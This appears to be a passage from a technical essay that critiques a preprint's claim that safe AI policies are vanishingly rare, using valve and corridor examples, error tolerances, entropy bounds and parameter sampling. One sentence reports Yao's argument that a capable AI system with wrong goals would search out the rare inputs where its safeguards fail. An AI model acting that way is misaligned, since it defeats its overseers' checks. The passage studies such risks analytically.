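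Installing the filter solves this. If both sides accept the half-open position, it is the only safe output on the 512 high-pressure readings, and either holding or half-opening is safe on the other 512. The number of safe policies rises from zero to 2^512, or about 1.3 × 10^154. The safe fraction is about 3.6 × 10^-335, which is smaller than for the original valve with its single safe policy. The important change for these stakeholders is that safe policies now exist, which is barely visible in the fraction.

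Researchers can also study disagreement without counting policies. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi considers a group of agents, including humans, who must reach approximate agreement on a set of objectives, and proves a lower bound on how much they have to communicate. Once there are enough agents or enough objectives, no amount of computing power can avoid this communication. The result concerns the effort of reaching an agreement and implies nothing about how many policies would satisfy it.

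### Why "does no harm" gives no bound

An informal definition of safety, such as "the valve must do no harm", gives neither of the two numbers that the product formula needs for every input. One engineer may think that any release of gas is harmful, which makes all 1,024 readings critical. Another may think that a release is harmless whenever the wind sensor is on, which leaves 512 critical readings. Both are trying to prevent harm, but their safe fractions differ by 154 orders of magnitude.

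Even engineers who agree about the harm can get different fractions if they describe the outputs differently. Suppose the controller writes one of 99 messages to a log whenever it holds the valve shut, and none when it opens the valve. The log has no effect on when gas escapes. An engineer who ignores it counts two outputs, one of them safe, and finds a fraction of 5.6 × 10^-309 for "never open". An engineer who counts each message as a separate output finds that 99 of 100 outputs are safe, which gives a fraction of 3.4 × 10^-5. If the controller instead wrote the 99 messages when it opened the valve, only one of the 100 outputs would be safe and the fraction would be 10^-2048.

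Yao argues that nobody can write down a complete specification of safety, and describes the specification for a rule like "don't manipulate humans" as infinite and unknowable. If that is right, nobody can calculate the exact fraction of policies that are safe either, and the assumption that there is one safe policy has no more support than the assumption of any other number.

An upper bound doesn't require a complete specification of safety. If engineers agree that opening the valve is dangerous on at least 100 readings, the safe fraction is at most 2^-100, or about 7.9 × 10^-31, whatever they later decide about the other 924. To prove a double-exponential bound for an AI system, Yao would need to identify a fixed share of inputs for which a fixed share of outputs is certainly unsafe, and then show that the system can realise every table.

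## Policies that act over several steps

The valve's output has no effect on the next reading, so an analyst can judge each row of its table separately. Many systems do affect their next input. A robot that turns left enters a different room from one that turns right, and the danger of its next move depends on which room it is in. For such systems, the product formula can give the wrong fraction. A policy may never reach some of the situations in its table, in which case its choices there can do no harm. Some harms also result from a sequence of actions that are each harmless alone.

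### A corridor with five cells

Suppose a corridor has five cells in a row, with a hazard beyond the fifth. An agent, a system that chooses a sequence of actions, starts in cell 1. In each cell it can go left, go right, stay or stop. Going left from cell 1 takes it out of the corridor, and going right from cell 5 takes it into the hazard. Stopping ends the episode (one complete run).

The agent has no memory, so it takes the same action every time it is in a given cell. Its policy assigns one of four actions to each of five cells, so there are 4^5 = 1,024 possible policies. The table below gives the number of safe policies under six definitions of safety. The last column gives the fraction that are safe in a corridor of 1,024 cells.

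| Definition of safety | Safe policies | Safe fraction | Safe fraction with 1,024 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reaches the hazard from cell 1 | 1,023 | 0.999 | 1 - 3.1 × 10^-617 |
| Never reaches the hazard from any starting cell | 768 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cannot reach the hazard from cell 1 on a slippery floor | 781 | 0.763 | 1 - 1.2 × 10^-128 |
| Leaves by the left from cell 1 | 256 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
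| Never chooses "right" in any cell | 243 | 0.237 | 1.2 × 10^-128 |
| Takes the one prescribed action in every cell | 1 | 0.00098 | 3.1 × 10^-617 |

The agent reaches the hazard from cell 1 only if its policy goes right in all five cells. At the first cell where the policy chooses another action, the agent stops, stays forever, or steps left. Stepping left takes it out of the corridor or into a cell that sends it right again, so it never gets any further. Only one policy is therefore unsafe, and the other 1,023 are safe.

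If the agent can start in any cell, a safe policy must not choose "right" in cell 5, because that leads straight into the hazard. The row for cell 5 therefore has three safe entries. The other four rows can contain anything, because the agent can enter the hazard only from cell 5, so there are 3 × 4^4 = 768 safe policies. Another 255 policies are safe from cell 1 but not from every cell. They all choose "right" in cell 5, but an agent that follows one of them from cell 1 never reaches cell 5.

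On the slippery floor, every action except "stop" may move the agent one cell to the right instead of having its usual effect. A policy is safe if the agent can never reach the hazard from cell 1, however often it slips. Staying or going left cannot guarantee this, since the agent might slip at every step, but "stop" always halts it. The 3^5 = 243 policies that never use "stop" are therefore unsafe, and the other 781 are safe.

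To leave by the left, the agent must go left in cell 1. If it goes right there, it will go right again each time it returns. Any of the four actions is allowed in each of the other four cells, which gives 4^4 = 256 policies. Banning "right" leaves three actions in each cell, which gives 3^5 = 243 policies. If an engineer prescribes the action for every cell, only one policy complies.

The product formula gives the correct count for four of these definitions, because each amounts to a separate list of allowed actions for every cell. It fails for the two that depend on what can happen from cell 1, with or without slipping. Under those definitions, every action in every cell belongs to some safe policy, so a row-by-row count excludes no actions and gives a fraction of 1.

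The opposite mistake is to treat "right" as unsafe in every cell. This counts only 243 policies as safe, although 1,023 avoid the hazard when the agent starts in cell 1. The mistake is unavoidable with Yao's harm function, which does not depend on the agent's cell.

### Safe from the start, or safe everywhere

Researchers who build safe agents use both kinds of definition. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) requires a policy's probability of never breaking the safety rule to stay above a chosen threshold from each possible initial state. In the corridor without slipping, that probability is either 0 or 1, so this condition gives a count of 1,023 when the agent starts from cell 1.

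In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) aim to retrain an agent for new tasks without losing its safety on the old one. They call an action unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. A policy is safe if it picks a safe action in every state that has an unsafe one, including states the agent never reaches. Only cell 5 has an unsafe action, so the count is 768. On the slippery floor, "stop" would be the only safe action in cell 5, so the count would drop to 256.

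Belardinelli is an author of both papers, so the difference probably reflects the papers' purposes more than any disagreement about what safety means. *SafeAdapt* needs only a list of forbidden actions, which an engineer can often write without knowing exactly how the environment responds to the other actions. Working out which states the agent can reach requires knowing more about the environment.

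*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) gives a third definition, for agents that make public decisions such as setting tax rates. Under this definition, a policy is safe, or "nondestructive", if it is unlikely to choose an action that leaves society beyond recovery. More exactly, in every state the policy must have at least a chosen probability of picking an action after which the best possible policy could still achieve a chosen minimum of expected social welfare.

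If the hazard is the only place from which no policy can reach the minimum, Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition also gives 768. It allows going right in cell 4, because a good policy could still turn back from cell 5, but it doesn't allow going right in cell 5. As in *SafeAdapt*, the test applies in every state, so it also rejects the 255 policies that go right in cell 5 but would never reach that cell from cell 1.

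Testing every state is useful because the agent may not start where its designers expect. Only 1 policy reaches the hazard from cell 1, but 4 do from cell 2, 16 from cell 3, 64 from cell 4 and 256 from cell 5. But if the hazard is unavoidable from even one state, every policy counts as unsafe. Suppose the floor of cell 5 slopes so steeply that every action there, including stopping, ends in the hazard. From cell 1, only the 4 policies that go right in cells 1 to 4 are unsafe, so 1,020 remain safe. From cell 5, every policy is unsafe, so none passes a test that covers every cell.

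Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) conclude in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that safety has to be a property of whole policies, rather than of each action in each state. In their counterexample, a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state, but differ in what they do afterwards and how often they return. Likewise, in the corridor, the one policy that reaches the hazard from cell 1 goes right in cell 3, and so do many policies that don't reach it.

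The states that matter also differ from one policy to another. In *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies*, Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz (2022) look for a small set of states that contains most of a given policy's runs. In their experiments on a grid, different policies had very different sets. They suggest that a manufacturer could test mainly the states in such a set, at much lower cost than testing all of them. For a corridor agent that stops in cell 1, the set contains only cell 1.

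### Longer corridors

With L cells there are 4^L policies, and still only one of them reaches the hazard from cell 1, so the unsafe fraction is 4^(-L). If the agent reads its position as an n-bit number, the corridor can have L = 2^n cells, which makes the unsafe fraction 4^(-2^n), or 2^(-2·2^n). Unsafe policies, rather than safe ones, are now double-exponentially rare.

With ten bits, the unsafe fraction is about 3.1 × 10^-617. If safety instead means taking the prescribed action in every cell, the safe fraction is this same number. The class of policies is the same in both cases, so an analyst cannot tell from its size alone whether safe or unsafe policies are rare.

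The unsafe fraction is small because the agent starts far from the hazard. If the agent must take d steps to the right to reach the hazard, the unsafe fraction is 4^(-d), however many cells lie behind the agent. If it starts one step away, a quarter of policies are unsafe, even in a corridor with a million cells. A building with many routes to the hazard would have more unsafe policies than a corridor with one route.

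The calculation also does not depend on the destination being bad. If the shaft were a charging point, only one policy in 4^L would reach it from cell 1. Policies picked uniformly at random seldom take the agent far down a long corridor.

The double exponential also comes from counting tables instead of what the agent does. Starting from cell 1 of the five-cell corridor, the agent can follow only 16 different courses. It can go right until some cell and then go left, stay or stop there, which makes 3 × 5 = 15 courses, or it can go right all the way. Many of the 1,024 tables therefore produce the same course, and the 768 that don't send the agent right from cell 1 produce only three. With L cells there are 3L + 1 courses, so in the corridor of 1,024 cells, one course in 3,073 reaches the hazard, a fraction that is only exponentially small in n.

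### The stop action

A quarter of all policies for the corridor choose "stop" in cell 1. These policies are safe when the agent starts in cell 1, because it stops there and never uses the other rows of the table. More generally, if an agent always starts in the same state and has K actions there, one of which is to stop harmlessly, at least 1/K of its policies are safe. Adding more states, even hazardous ones, does not lower this bound.

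If the class contains every table and safety means avoiding harm from the start, no double-exponential upper bound on the safe fraction can hold for systems of this kind. But the safe fraction guaranteed by stopping shrinks quickly as the number of possible starting states grows, because the agent has to stop in each of them. With s starting states and four actions, the guaranteed fraction is only 4^(-s).

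In the valve example, each of the 1,024 readings starts a separate one-step episode, so the "hold" action guarantees only that at least one policy in 2^1024 is safe. A chatbot is more like the valve than the corridor in this respect, because users can open a conversation with any of an enormous number of prompts, and a policy that refuses one dangerous request may not refuse another.

Stopping must also be harmless where the agent does it. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice learning to fly a radio-controlled helicopter, who at first stays low enough that the helicopter would land safely if shut down. Higher up, shutting it down would cause a crash. If stopping were harmful in cells 4 and 5 of the corridor, five more policies would be unsafe from cell 1, leaving 1,018 safe. The number that are safe from every cell would halve, from 768 to 384.

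Engineers can add a protective action from outside the policy. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes systems that check each action the agent proposes and replace unsafe ones before they take effect, for example by handing control to a failsafe controller. An interlock that turned "right" into "stop" in cell 5 would make all 1,024 policies safe from every cell.

### Safety and doing nothing

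Computer scientists have a formal notion of safety that fits the stop action well. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished safety properties, which mean that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which mean that something must happen. In one of Lamport's examples, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. The safety property is that the first never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one, which is true if neither process ever moves.

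*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction between safety and liveness exact. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program ends. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its runs are in the set. A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation could make satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies it.

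"Never reaches the hazard" is a safety property, because a run breaks it the moment the agent enters the hazard. "Eventually leaves by the left" is a liveness property, because an agent that has wandered for a thousand steps might still leave on the next one.

A system that does nothing satisfies most everyday examples of safety properties, but not every property that meets Alpern and Schneider's definition. The programming newsletter Computer Things is therefore too general in saying that a system satisfies all safety properties if it "just sits there and does nothing". Alpern and Schneider count "the value of x differs in any two successive states" as a safety property, and an idle program violates it at once. Inaction can also violate a deadline. If an agent must leave the corridor within ten steps and is still inside after the tenth, nothing it does later can undo the violation. Before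 using inaction as the example of a safe policy, an analyst therefore has to check that the definition of safety doesn't require action by a certain time.

The usual reply to counts such as 1,023 out of 1,024 is that a useful system must also act. Only 256 of those 1,023 policies ever leave the corridor. The other 767 stop somewhere, stay in one cell forever, or go back and forth between two cells. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's method for making any existing policy safe has the same problem, because it blocks every action it cannot verify. They acknowledge that with a poor enough model of society, the resulting policy would take no action.

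Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property, so an analyst can count the policies that satisfy both parts. Suppose the agent has to inspect cell 3 and then leave by the left. The safety part is that it never enters the hazard and never leaves before visiting cell 3. The liveness part is that it eventually leaves. Of the 1,024 policies, 767 satisfy the safety part and 256 satisfy the liveness part, but none satisfies both. The agent would have to go right in cell 2 on the way out and left on the way back, which is impossible without memory.

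Goodall and Belardinelli handle rules that depend on history by combining the agent's state with a record of the relevant past. In the corridor, one bit can record whether the agent has visited cell 3. The table now has ten rows, one for each cell before the visit and one for each cell after it, so there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 policies. To complete the inspection, the agent must go right in cells 1 and 2 before the visit and left in cells 3, 2 and 1 afterwards. The other five rows can contain any action, so 4^5 = 1,024 policies succeed, which is one in every 1,024 policies.

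The denominator of this fraction still includes all policies, even those that could never complete the inspection, so counting only capable policies would give a different fraction. If the inspection point is in cell k of a longer corridor, the task fixes 2k - 1 rows and the fraction is 4^(-(2k-1)). The fraction depends on how far the agent has to go, and adding cells beyond the inspection point does not change it.

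## Allowing a small rate of unsafe outputs

In every count so far, a single unsafe output disqualifies a policy. Real equipment rarely has to meet that standard. Engineers choose an acceptable failure rate, and some researchers who train language models do the same. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which presents a method for training a model on a written set of safety rules, defines success in a way that allows a small probability of breaking the rules and a small probability of being unhelpful or needlessly restrictive.

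The tolerance ε is the largest rate of unsafe outputs a policy can have and still count as safe. Yao claims that the impossibility results still hold if a small tolerance is allowed. This is nearly right for the valve that must never open, but under other definitions of safety, a tolerance of 2 per cent can raise the safe fraction from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

### Counting tables with a few errors

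In the example of the valve with two sensors where opening is always unsafe, one table never opens the valve, and four tables open it on exactly one reading. If the plant tolerates an error on one reading in four, all five tables count as safe, and the safe fraction rises from 1/16 to 5/16.

With N inputs, the number of tables with exactly k unsafe rows is the binomial coefficient C(N, k), which is the number of ways to choose k rows out of N. A tolerance of ε allows up to εN unsafe rows, rounded down, so:

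safe fraction = [C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + ... + C(N, εN)] / 2^N

For ten sensors, a tolerance of 1 per cent allows up to ten unsafe rows out of 1,024. One table has no unsafe rows, 1,024 tables have one, 523,776 have two, and so on up to ten, for a total of about 3.4 × 10^23. This is a fraction of about 1.9 × 10^-285 of the 1.8 × 10^308 possible tables.

Long sums of binomial coefficients are awkward, so mathematicians usually replace them with a bound that uses the binary entropy function:

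H(ε) = -ε·log2(ε) - (1 - ε)·log2(1 - ε)

This function measures, in bits, the uncertainty of an event with probability ε. It is 0 when ε is 0, about 0.08 at 1 per cent, 0.47 at 10 per cent and 1 at 50 per cent. Galvin (2014), in *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting*, proves that for ε up to 1/2 the sum of the coefficients is at most 2^(N·H(ε)). The safe fraction is therefore at most 2^(-N(1-H(ε))).

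To prove this, we pick a passing table uniformly at random. The entropy of this choice is the base-2 logarithm of the number of passing tables. It is at most the sum of the entropies of the separate rows, because dependence between rows can only reduce the total entropy. By symmetry, every row has the same chance of being unsafe, and that chance is at most ε because at most a fraction ε of the rows in any passing table are unsafe. Each row therefore has entropy at most H(ε), so the total over N rows is at most N·H(ε).

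The table compares the exact fraction with this bound for the ten-sensor valve that must never open.

| Tolerance (ε) | Unsafe rows allowed | Safe fraction | Entropy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.6 × 10^-309 | 5.6 × 10^-309 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 5.7 × 10^-306 | 1.8 × 10^-305 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.9 × 10^-285 | 4.5 × 10^-284 |
| 10% | 102 | 4.0 × 10^-166 | 2.1 × 10^-164 |
| 45% | 460 | 0.0006 | 0.006 |
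| 50% | 512 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 55% | 563 | 0.999 | 1 |

The bound is always close on this scale. *Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube* (2026) includes a matching lower bound. For a fixed ε below 1/2, the largest coefficient in the sum is already within a factor of about √N of 2^(N·H(ε)), so no better exponent is possible.

For this valve, a small tolerance barely weakens the scarcity theorem. Allowing 1 per cent of errors raises the fraction by 23 orders of magnitude, but only to 10^-285. In bits, the requirement falls from 1,024 to about 946. For any fixed tolerance ε below 50 per cent, the fraction keeps its double-exponential form, with the constant c equal to 1 - H(ε). With twenty sensors, even a tolerance of 45 per cent leaves a fraction below 10^-2280.

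A plant's operators would not accept a 1 per cent limit anyway. If the controller took a reading every second and all readings were equally common, a policy at that limit would release gas about once every 100 seconds. Yao similarly calculates that an AI system making 1,000 decisions a second with an error rate of one in a billion would still fail about every 11.6 days.

### The base unsafe rate

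If we fill in each row of the valve's table by flipping a coin, about half of the rows will be "open", so the fraction of safe policies jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between tolerances of 45 and 55 per cent. Where the jump occurs depends on the base unsafe rate u, the chance that an output picked at random on a given input is unsafe. For this valve, u is 50 per cent.

The controller with 100 outputs, exactly one of them unsafe on each reading, has a base unsafe rate of 1 per cent. A random table for ten sensors then has about ten unsafe rows, and the jump comes at a much lower tolerance.

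| Tolerance (ε) | Safe fraction, ten sensors | Safe fraction, twenty sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 × 10^-5 | 10^-4577 |
| 0.5% | 0.058 | below 10^-704 |
| 0.9% | 0.43 | below 10^-23 |
| 1% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1.1% | 0.67 | above 1 - 10^-22 |
| 2% | 0.998 | above 1 - 10^-1782 |

The jump is steeper with more sensors, because the share of unsafe rows in a random table tends to be closer to u. With twenty sensors, increasing the tolerance from 0.9 to 1.1 per cent raises the fraction of safe policies from almost 0 to almost 1. A double-exponentially small fraction at zero tolerance therefore doesn't indicate how large the fraction is at a tolerance slightly above u.

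The general exponent is the relative entropy of ε to u, which is another name for the KL divergence:

D(ε‖u) = ε·log2(ε/u) + (1 - ε)·log2((1 - ε)/(1 - u))

For ε below u, the safe fraction is at most 2^(-N·D(ε‖u)), by a theorem of Wassily Hoeffding. *Reducing measurement error with adaptivity* (2026) states the theorem as a bound on the probability of unusually many successes in a series of independent trials, and counting each safe row as a success gives the bound above. When u = 1/2, D(ε‖u) equals 1 - H(ε), which gives the entropy bound, and when ε = 0, the bound becomes (1 - u)^N, the product formula for perfect safety.

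*Entropy methods in combinatorics* (2026) gives a one-line proof that relative entropy is never negative. It is zero only when ε equals u. As the tolerance approaches u from below, the exponent shrinks to zero and the bound stops excluding anything. Above u, the same expression instead limits the fraction of policies that are unsafe, and it gives the figures for 1.1 and 2 per cent in the last column.

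With few inputs, it is better to add up the exact terms than to use the relative-entropy bound. According to *Nearly tight universal bounds for the binomial tail probabilities* (2022), the bound has the correct rate of exponential decay, but its ratio to the true probability can grow without limit. For ten sensors, u = 1 per cent and ε = 0.5 per cent, the bound is about 0.2 and the true fraction is 0.058. A lower bound in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026) implies that the relative-entropy bound is at most about 3√k times the true fraction when the tolerance allows exactly k unsafe rows. That factor hardly matters when the fraction has hundreds of zeros after the decimal point.

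When some inputs are more dangerous than others, the fraction of safe policies jumps as the tolerance reaches the average unsafe rate across all inputs. Under the rule "never open when the pressure sensor is on", a random output is unsafe half the time on 512 readings and never on the other 512, so the average is 25 per cent. A tolerance of 1 per cent raises the fraction from 7.5 × 10^-155 to only 2.4 × 10^-134. If the valve must stay shut only when the pressure and heat sensors are both on, the average is 12.5 per cent, and with a tolerance of 15 per cent, more than 99.9 per cent of policies count as safe.

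With only ten critical readings, the average falls to about 0.5 per cent. A tolerance of 1 per cent allows ten errors, so every policy passes, including one that opens the valve on all ten critical readings. To exclude that policy, an engineer would have to set the tolerance as a share of the critical readings instead of all readings.

The base rate also depends on how serious a harm has to be before it counts. Of the controller's 100 outputs in the earlier example, 39 do minor damage and one is catastrophic. If only catastrophes count, u is 1 per cent, and the fraction of policies that pass with a tolerance of 2 per cent is 0.998. If minor damage counts too, u is 40 per cent and the fraction that pass with the same tolerance is below 10^-187.

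Yao expects the acceptable rate of unsafe outputs to shrink towards zero as AI systems become more capable. He borrows the F-N curve from risk analysis, which sets the highest acceptable frequency F for accidents that kill N people. The limit is F·N^α ≤ k, with α at least 1, so an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be at least ten times rarer. More capable systems can do more damage, so society will demand lower error rates from them.

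Whether a low tolerance makes safe policies rare depends on how likely a random output is to be catastrophic. Suppose a system has 2^40 possible inputs, about 1.1 × 10^12, and society requires a catastrophe rate of at most one in a billion. A policy then passes if its output is catastrophic on at most 1,099 inputs. If a random output is catastrophic with probability 10^-10, a random policy fails on about 110 inputs, so nearly every policy passes. If the probability is 10^-8, the average is about 11,000 inputs, and fewer than one policy in 10^3,000 passes. Telling which case applies to a real system requires an estimate of this probability, u, which Yao does not give.

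### Inputs that occur more often than others

Counting unsafe rows gives every input equal weight. Yao's definition of error allows unequal weights. It assigns a weight to every set of inputs, and a policy's alignment error is the total weight of the inputs on which it acts unsafely. If the weights reflect how often inputs occur in use, the alignment error is the rate of unsafe outputs.

Unequal weights can greatly change the safe fraction. Suppose five of the valve's readings each occur 19.8 per cent of the time, and the other 1,019 share the remaining 1 per cent. Opening is still unsafe on every reading, and the tolerance is 1 per cent. A policy can now open on all 1,019 rare readings without exceeding the tolerance, but opening on any of the five common readings exceeds it nearly twentyfold. A policy is therefore safe if and only if it holds on all five common readings, so the safe fraction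 is 2^-5, or 1/32. With equal weights, the same tolerance gave 1.9 × 10^-285.

The effect comes from the tolerance and the weights together. At zero tolerance, the fraction for this plant is still 2^-1024, because every reading sometimes occurs.

Hoeffding's inequality for weighted sums bounds the fraction of safe policies for any set of input weights. For the valve that must never open, the fraction is at most exp(-2(1/2 - ε)^2/S), where S is the sum of the squared weights of all inputs. The effective number of inputs is 1/S, which is 1,024 when all readings are equally common and about 5.1 in the example, where the bound is about 0.09. This number has to grow in proportion to 2^n for the fraction to be double-exponentially small.

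Irrelevant details can make the effective number of inputs grow that fast. Adding the control-room light sensor, with the light on half the time, splits the five common readings into ten, each with a weight of 9.9 per cent, and the fraction of safe policies falls to 2^-10. Ten such sensors would split the five readings into 5,120, each with a weight of about 0.02 per cent. A typical policy opens on about half of the rare readings, which uses up half of the 1 per cent tolerance. The other half allows 25 errors on the common readings, so the fraction is about 2^-4896. A text system could therefore handle a few common kinds of request and still have a very large effective number of inputs, if users phrase each kind in many equally common ways.

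A policy with a low error rate in ordinary use may also be easy to attack. In the example, most of the policies that pass open on hundreds of the rare readings, so anyone able to tamper with the sensors could release the gas. Yao similarly objects to average-case analysis, arguing that a capable system with the wrong goals will itself search for the rare cases in which its safeguards fail. Where that is a serious possibility, it is wrong to weight inputs by how often they occur in normal use.

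### Policies that choose at random

A tolerance is harder to avoid when the policy involves chance. Language models usually compute a probability for every token in their vocabulary and then draw one at random according to those probabilities. A randomising policy for the valve would give each reading a probability that the valve opens, instead of a fixed output. The scarcity theorem does not cover such systems, although Yao elsewhere objects to AI models partly because they are "stochastic black boxes".

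If any chance of an unsafe output makes a policy unsafe, then a policy that gives every output some probability is unsafe whenever at least one input is critical. The safe fraction of a class of such policies is therefore exactly zero. This holds even if the chance of opening the valve is one in 10^100 on each reading, so the result reflects the strictness of the definition more than any danger. Developers can avoid this result by setting the probability of unlikely outputs to zero before sampling.

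A cap on the probability of an unsafe output gives a more informative count. Since there are infinitely many probabilities between 0 and 1, one has to assume a distribution over them. Suppose the probability of opening is drawn uniformly and independently for each reading, and a safe policy must keep it to at most 1 per cent on every reading. Each reading then passes with probability 0.01, so the safe fraction is 0.01^1024, or 10^-2048. Requiring only that the average over all readings be at most 1 per cent raises the fraction to about 10^-1605, still far smaller than the fraction for deterministic policies with the same tolerance.

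This is because a uniform draw seldom produces a probability near zero. Half of deterministic rows are perfectly safe, but a row drawn uniformly has only a 1 per cent chance of being at least 99 per cent safe.

With more outputs, the choice between a cap on each input and a cap on the average can determine whether almost no policies or nearly all of them count as safe. If the ten-sensor controller has 100 outputs, one of them unsafe, and all ways of dividing the probability among them are equally likely, the unsafe output gets 1 per cent on average. A cap of 2 per cent on each reading allows about 86 per cent of the possible divisions, and since all 1,024 readings must pass, the safe fraction is about 2 × 10^-65. A cap of 2 per cent on the average allows nearly every policy, because the average over 1,024 readings is rarely far from 1 per cent. As with deterministic policies, the safe fraction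 jumps when the cap on the average passes the base unsafe rate.

### Yao's argument for carrying results over

Yao's "ε-Bound Inheritance Theorem" is meant to make all these calculations unnecessary. According to the theorem, an impossibility result for perfect safety also holds for every positive tolerance if it meets four conditions, one of which is that a policy's error changes continuously with its parameters. Yao concludes that if the perfectly safe parameter settings have measure zero, so do the settings with error at most ε.

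Yao's proof starts from the result that the perfectly safe set has measure zero. Yao then picks a tolerance δ, between 0 and ε, for which the safe set also has measure zero. Finally, Yao states that the ε-safe set lies inside the δ-safe set and concludes that the ε-safe set must have measure zero too.

But the stricter set lies inside the looser one, because a policy with an error of at most 0.5 per cent also has an error of at most 1 per cent. The larger set therefore need not have measure zero even if the smaller one does. In the valve example, one table passes at zero tolerance and 3.4 × 10^23 pass at 1 per cent. The inclusion is reversed in both versions of the preprint, in Theorem C.1 of the first and Theorem B.1 of the second.

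The step before it also has a gap. Yao cites a "Lemma A.3" for the existence of a suitable δ, but the second version has no such lemma. A.3 there is an axiom about training paths, in which tolerance does not appear.

The theorem is false, so correcting its proof would not help. A counterexample is a controller with a single dial θ, which can be set anywhere from 0 to 1. The controller opens the valve with probability θ on every reading, so its error is θ, which changes continuously with the dial. Only θ = 0 is perfectly safe, and a single point has length zero. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, however, every setting from 0 to 0.01 counts as safe, which is 1 per cent of the dial.

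One of Yao's conditions is that the original argument never uses ε = 0. The argument about the dial does use it, so the condition might seem to exclude this example. But an argument that really makes no use of ε = 0 already works for positive tolerances, so the inheritance theorem adds nothing to it.

The continuity condition even suggests the opposite conclusion. Suppose a network has one perfectly safe setting, from which every parameter can move slightly in either direction. If the error changes continuously, all settings close enough to it have an error below ε. Those settings fill a region whose volume may be tiny but is positive, however small ε is.

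The preprint uses ε for both the error rate and the size of a disturbance to the input, which may have contributed to the mistake. Yao calls a policy ε-robustly safe if its outputs stay out of a catastrophic set whenever the input moves by less than ε. Increasing ε therefore makes the requirement stricter when ε is the disturbance size, but looser when it is the error rate. The inclusion in the proof would be correct for disturbances, but the theorem defines its sets by error rate.

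In the valve example, if opening is dangerous only when all ten sensors are on, half of all policies are perfectly safe. If one sensor may give a false reading, the controller must not open the valve when all ten sensors read on, or on any of the ten readings that differ from this by one sensor, so the fraction falls to 2^-11, or about 0.0005. Allowing for two faulty sensors adds another 45 readings and reduces the fraction to 2^-56. With no faulty sensors, an error tolerance of 0.1 per cent would raise the fraction from one half to 1.

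Yao's formal definition of robustness does not capture this effect, because the size of ε makes no difference. The definition requires a safe output at every point near every input, and the same outputs count as catastrophic at every point. Since every input is near itself, this is equivalent to requiring safe outputs on all inputs.

Yao separately argues that verification stays hard at positive tolerances, but the proof covers only tolerances below 2^(-m), where m is the number of input bits. If all 2^m possible inputs carry equal weight, a policy's error is either zero or at least 2^(-m). A tolerance below 2^(-m) therefore allows no errors, and the result is equivalent to the zero-error result.

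Yao nevertheless places a tolerance of 10^-9 inside the hard region for "any sufficiently complex system". But the proof's threshold, 2^(-m), falls as complexity increases. It is already below 10^-9 at m = 30 bits, so the proof does not cover that tolerance for larger systems. Checking them might still be hard, but showing this would take a different argument.

### Yao's simulation

The second version of the preprint tests a positive tolerance numerically. Yao sampled 50,000 linear policies at random, each of which bases its output on a weighted sum of the parts of the input, and calculated each one's hazard probability. The most common hazard probabilities were around 0.05 to 0.08, and 0.372 per cent of the policies fell below the safety threshold of 0.01.

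This is evidence against extending the measure-zero results to positive tolerances, although Yao presents it as empirical support for those results. If the policies with a hazard below 0.01 had measure zero, a random sample would almost certainly contain none, but Yao found 186, or about one policy in 269. That rate corresponds to about 8 bits of constraint. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably between 0.32 and 0.43 per cent.

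The result is also very different from a count that treats rows as independent. If each of 1,024 equally common inputs had a separate 6 per cent chance of an unsafe output, at most about 1.4 × 10^-15 of policies would have an error rate of 1 per cent or less. In a linear policy, the same few weights determine the outputs on all inputs, so errors tend to occur together or not at all. This makes policies with very few or very many errors much more common than if each row were filled in independently at random.

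## Choosing the probability: counting functions or sampling networks

Every fraction so far counts all the policies in a class equally. Parameter sampling instead defines a policy's probability as the chance that a neural network with randomly drawn weights produces it, and such networks produce some policies far more often than others. The probability of "always hold" can then rise from 5.6 × 10^-309 to about one in a thousand or much higher, although the set of safe policies is the same.

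### Bertrand's paradox

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a puzzle that shows why "at random" needs a stated procedure. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circumference. Somebody randomly picks a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. What is the chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle?

Suppose we pick the two endpoints at random. If we turn the triangle so that one endpoint is at a corner, the chord is long enough when the other endpoint lands on the arc between the two remaining corners. That arc is a third of the circumference, so the chance is 1/3. We could instead pick a radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is long enough if the point lies in the inner half of the radius, so the chance is 1/2. A third method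 is to pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The midpoint has to fall within a circle with the same center, half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the chance is 1/4.

All three methods spread probability evenly, but over different things. The same choice arises with the valve. Flipping a coin for each row spreads probability evenly over tables. An engineer could instead pick how many readings open the valve, with every number from 0 to 1,024 equally likely, and then pick which ones. Only "always hold" opens on zero readings, so its chance is 1/1,025, or about 0.00098. For the same plant, that is 305 orders of magnitude higher than its chance under the uniform count.

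Despite the paradox, some procedures are better choices than others. If people throw straws at a circle on the floor, the way they throw determines the chance of a long chord, and they can measure that chance. Similarly, engineers usually draw a neural network's weights at random before training it. Parameter sampling describes that step, whereas counting functions corresponds to flipping 1,024 coins, which hardly anyone would do to build a controller.

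### A single threshold unit

The simplest network for the valve is a single threshold unit, also called a perceptron. It multiplies each sensor's reading (1 for on, 0 for off) by a weight, adds the results, and opens the valve if the sum is above zero. Suppose the unit has no bias term and each weight comes independently from a continuous distribution that is symmetric about zero, such as a bell curve.

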